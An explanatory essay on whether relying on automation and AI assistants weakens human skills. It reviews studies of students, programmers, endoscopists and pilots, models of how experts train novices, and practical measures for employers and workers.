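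In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by in case of failure. Designers automated what they could and left the operator the tasks they "cannot think how to automate". Emergencies take more skill than normal running, but operators lost skill during months of watching screens. Experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make it swing back and forth. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators can end up performing like beginners if they stop running the plant by hand.

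Knowledge fades too, because people remember what they use often and understand what they have tried out. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that later operators could not be expected to have. Supervising the computer doesn't keep operators in practice. Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour, and operators required to keep a log could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

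Research on pilots supports part of this. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, in which cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened the parts of their judgement used to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

### Learning with AI

Writers on AI often describe three different findings as loss of skill, though evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. A person may do worse than others when she has to work without the tool, put in less effort, or lose an ability for months or years.

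*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which took place in mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Some of the nearly 1,000 students could use GPT-4 while they did practice problems, either through an ordinary chat window or through a tutor version that gave hints instead of solutions. According to PsyPost, the trial covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions. Students with the chat window scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took without it. Students with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice but about the same as students without AI in the exam, so the hints largely prevented the harm.

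Adults learning at work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave an AI assistant to half of 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library new to all of them. On a quiz without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which puts its average member at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Finding errors is also the skill someone supervising an AI programmer most needs. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

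Screen recordings showed that the programmers used the assistant in different ways. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Another four kept asking it to find and fix their mistakes, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed the errors themselves, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. But the programmers chose their own methods, and the keener ones may have preferred asking about concepts.

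Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after sessions with AI of only 10 to 15 minutes. In the larger of their two experiments on fractions, 585 people took a short test and then did 11 problems. About half of the people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used the AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others.

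| Group | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI, asked mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Had AI, asked for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI, reported not using it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

The last row is a reason for caution about concluding that asking for answers is harmful and asking for hints is safe. People who ignored the AI can't have learned anything from it, yet they beat the group without AI by 12 points. Whatever led them to ignore it, such as confidence or interest in the problems, probably helped them at the end, and people who wanted answers may have done poorly partly because they lacked it. The groups had done about equally well on the short test, but that had only three easy questions. The comparison between 71% and 77% is more reliable because people were randomly assigned to have the AI or not.

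Participants lost nothing by guessing, so how often they skipped problems is a measure of effort. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, while the others skipped 11%. In the larger experiment the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect, because its entry rule let weaker participants stay in the AI group by copying the AI's answers.

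Some of the newest trials found that using AI did little to improve how people performed without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people playing a board game with AI advice finished a round holding 27 of 64 discs on average, against 22 for people without it. They had no reliable advantage when they later played alone, and those who did best with the AI tended to do worse without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute alone, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. People chose whether to ask, so part of this gap may come from existing differences between the two groups.

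Other trials found gains, which tended to come when people did the thinking and the AI responded to it. Fan (2026) brings several of these trials together in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and coached them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, mathematics help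 written by ChatGPT produced a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for no help.

Most of these trials tested people within minutes or days. The longest gap that Fan reports is 45 days, in Barcaui's trial of 120 students. On a surprise test, students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way. That is a lasting difference in what they had learned, but they had not lost anything they once knew, because they, like nearly everyone in these trials, were learning something new.

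Records of students' ordinary study suggest that the effect also occurs outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on the kinds of mathematics problem that AI can solve. According to Fan, their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones. If the students had been weaker than earlier ones, scores on both should have fallen.

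Many of these trials used models that are now old, such as GPT-4, but that may matter little for chatbots. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no significant difference by model version or by how long students used the tool. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that carry out a whole task to harm learning more than chatbots do, because people no longer even have to work out what to ask.

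### People who already have the skill

The main evidence that AI weakens existing skill comes from a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations they did without AI before and after they began using it routinely. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The margin of error puts the drop between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points (HMP Global Learning Network).

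This was a comparison over time, not a trial, and doctors have published several objections, which Margondai and colleagues summarise. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. The study didn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths. If the doctors had become less skilled, one would also expect them to find fewer adenomas per examination and fewer advanced growths, but neither measure fell significantly. The drop in detection did remain after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, advised caution about blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

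Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the computer to point out adenomas, rather than lost the ability to see them. Testing the doctors again after a month without AI would help show which happened, because a habit of waiting should fade faster than a lost skill returns.

In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 people who work with information how much effort they had put in on 936 occasions when they used generative AI. Those who were more confident in the AI reported doing less critical thinking. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such reports describe an experience and don't demonstrate a loss of skill. Thinking less about a task can also be sensible, as when an accountant trusts a spreadsheet's sums and spends the time checking a doubtful invoice.

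One natural experiment suggests that harm to beginners can wear off quickly. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, its less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code than they had with it, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. *AI and jobs* (2025) reports this, based on a study of 36,000 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site. If ChatGPT had damaged the beginners' skills, their work should have got worse when they lost access to it, but they had used it for only a few months.

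Research on calculators is also somewhat reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving. There is good reason to expect a different result from language models, because they can also decide what to calculate, which a calculator leaves to the pupil. But the evidence for a difference is still limited.

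Many workers feel that AI is teaching them things. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft software developers, 36.9% of whom described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. Some said they had learned new skills. The survey didn't test them without AI, so it can't show whether they could now do that work alone. People do sometimes judge their own learning correctly, though. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the group that worked without AI reported learning more and had in fact learned more.

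### Curiosity and variety

Researchers have hardly studied whether using AI makes people less curious. Fan describes a 2025 trial with 117 people in which those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but gained no more knowledge and checked their own progress less. Their interest in the task for its own sake was no different. Liu and colleagues' participants skipped more problems after using AI, at least in the first experiment, but people can give up on a fraction problem without losing interest in how things work. If Loewenstein was right that curiosity comes from noticing a gap in one's knowledge, an instant answer could close the gap before anyone has time to wonder about it, or it could reveal another gap. Nobody has shown which happens more often.

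AI could also take away the work that makes people curious. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks from their occupations. The tasks that AI was more likely to affect scored higher for novelty, creativity, happiness and freedom, while the others scored higher for human contact. A job that lost its more novel and creative tasks would give people less to be curious about, even if they remained curious. However, these are ratings of tasks, and the researchers didn't follow anyone whose job had changed.

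AI's effect on the variety of people's ideas is clearest while they are using it. For example, stories written with AI suggestions resembled one another. It is less certain whether the effect lasts. In two experiments with about 1,100 people, Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that help from a language model improved creative performance at the time but tended to weaken it when people later worked alone. Each experiment took place in a single session, so they can't show how years of use would affect people's taste.

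### Who trains the next experts?

Beginners have traditionally done dull work in exchange for training. A junior lawyer reads boxes of documents and sees how a partner decides which ones matter. If AI can read the documents, the partner has less reason to hire her. Firms have already reduced their hiring of beginners most in the jobs most exposed to AI.

A firm that trains beginners also can't keep all the benefit. Suppose training a junior costs £90,000 more than having AI do her work, and makes her worth £200,000 more to employers over her career. The training produces a net gain of £110,000, but once rivals can see how good she is, her firm has to pay her most of what she is worth or lose her. If it keeps only £80,000 of the £200,000, it ends up £10,000 worse off than if it had used AI. There is some evidence both that juniors benefit from working with experienced colleagues and that their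 employers lose part of that benefit. Natalia Emanuel and colleagues studied office closures and later orders to return at a large American company. Young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code, and other firms were more likely to poach them.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that automation can damage training even if no beginner loses a job. In its model, people work for one period as novices and one as experts, and each novice acquires exactly the skill of the expert she works for. Each expert's project needs a fixed amount of routine work. Machines do some of it, and in Ide's numerical example 1.7 novices do the rest. Because there are as many novices as experts, only 59% of experts can staff a project. These are the most skilled experts, since novices accept lower pay to learn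 from them. The other 41% train nobody, and their methods are lost. Each generation therefore learns only from the more skilled experts of the one before, and output grows by 30% a period.

Now suppose machines can do more of the routine work, and each project needs only 1.2 novices. Output immediately rises by 68%. Part of the gain comes from the machines, which do the newly automated work twice as well as novices did, raising each team's output by 41%. The rest comes from weaker experts, who can now hire the novices that the best experts no longer need. Every novice still has a job, but 83% of experts are now training someone. The next generation therefore also learns from mediocre experts, and growth falls to about 10% a period.

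| Periods after the change | Output without more automation | Output with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 168 |
| 1 | 130 | 184 |
| 2 | 170 | 202 |
| 3 | 222 | 221 |
| 4 | 289 | 242 |

Ide's discount rate implies periods of ten years, so the automated economy stays ahead for almost thirty years and then falls behind for good.

Novices would pay to keep their places with the best experts, because the skills they learn would raise their later earnings. But they can't borrow against those skills, because a bank can't repossess a skill. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable, and their wages can't fall below zero. The best experts therefore ignore part of what the training they provide is worth to others. If people care enough about the future, this leads the experts to automate more than is good for the economy as a whole.

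Ide's result reverses if automation saves experts so much time that the best of them run more projects and train more people than before. It also depends on machines doing only routine work. If AI could supply the expert's judgement too, who had trained whom would matter much less for output. There is no direct evidence yet that juniors are moving to weaker mentors, only press reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

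Catalini and colleagues describe a more familiar problem, in which beginners lose the chance to practice. In their model, people build expertise from study and practice, and the two multiply, so study can't make up for having no practice. If both count equally, cutting practice to a quarter halves the rate at which people gain expertise. Simulated practice can fill the gap, but if the simulation is unrealistic, an hour of it counts for less than an hour of real practice.

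### What employers and workers can do

Workers can attempt a task themselves first, then ask AI to criticise the attempt. Kumar and colleagues tested something close to this in their empathy trial and found large gains, but they didn't compare trying first with asking first or follow people at work. Withholding help altogether is probably a mistake. Fan describes a term-long trial with 329 students in which those who received direct advice had about three times the odds of revising their work compared with those who received only questions to reflect on. Trying first may also be a hard habit to keep. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway.

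A worker can also write down her own prediction before she sees the AI's, and check both against what happens. If her sales forecasts missed by 10% on average last year and 15% this year, in a market that was no harder to predict, that is an early sign that her forecasting is getting worse. Researchers don't appear to have tested whether keeping such a record preserves skill in people who use AI. It may not, since volunteers in the forecasting tournaments improved little with experience alone, even though the organisers scored every forecast.

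Review by an experienced colleague has better evidence behind it, but that evidence comes from Emanuel and colleagues' study of engineers, which looked at people giving feedback to people. Having juniors check AI's output is different and largely untested, and Bainbridge's example of log-keepers suggests that people can read without taking anything in. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, two programmers had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code. They scored 86%, more than any other group that used AI, but a group of two is too small to prove much.

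Bainbridge proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. Some may welcome this, as she knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were there to stop them. A hospital could similarly schedule some examinations without AI, but the endoscopists were already doing some without it when their detection rate fell. If AI caused the drop, occasional practice wasn't enough to prevent it, and no trial has established how much practice is enough.

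Firms can also protect junior posts where AI could do the work more cheaply, though the case for this is theoretical because nobody has yet run a trial. A single firm that tries it will probably lose money unless its juniors stay, so an industry-wide agreement or a public subsidy would be more likely to last. Preserving the number of posts may not be enough. In Ide's model, growth slows even though every novice keeps a job, because fewer novices work beside the best experts. A subsidy for every junior hire would not fix that, and a subsidy only for hiring by the best experts would require someone to identify them, which is hardest in fields where good judges disagree.
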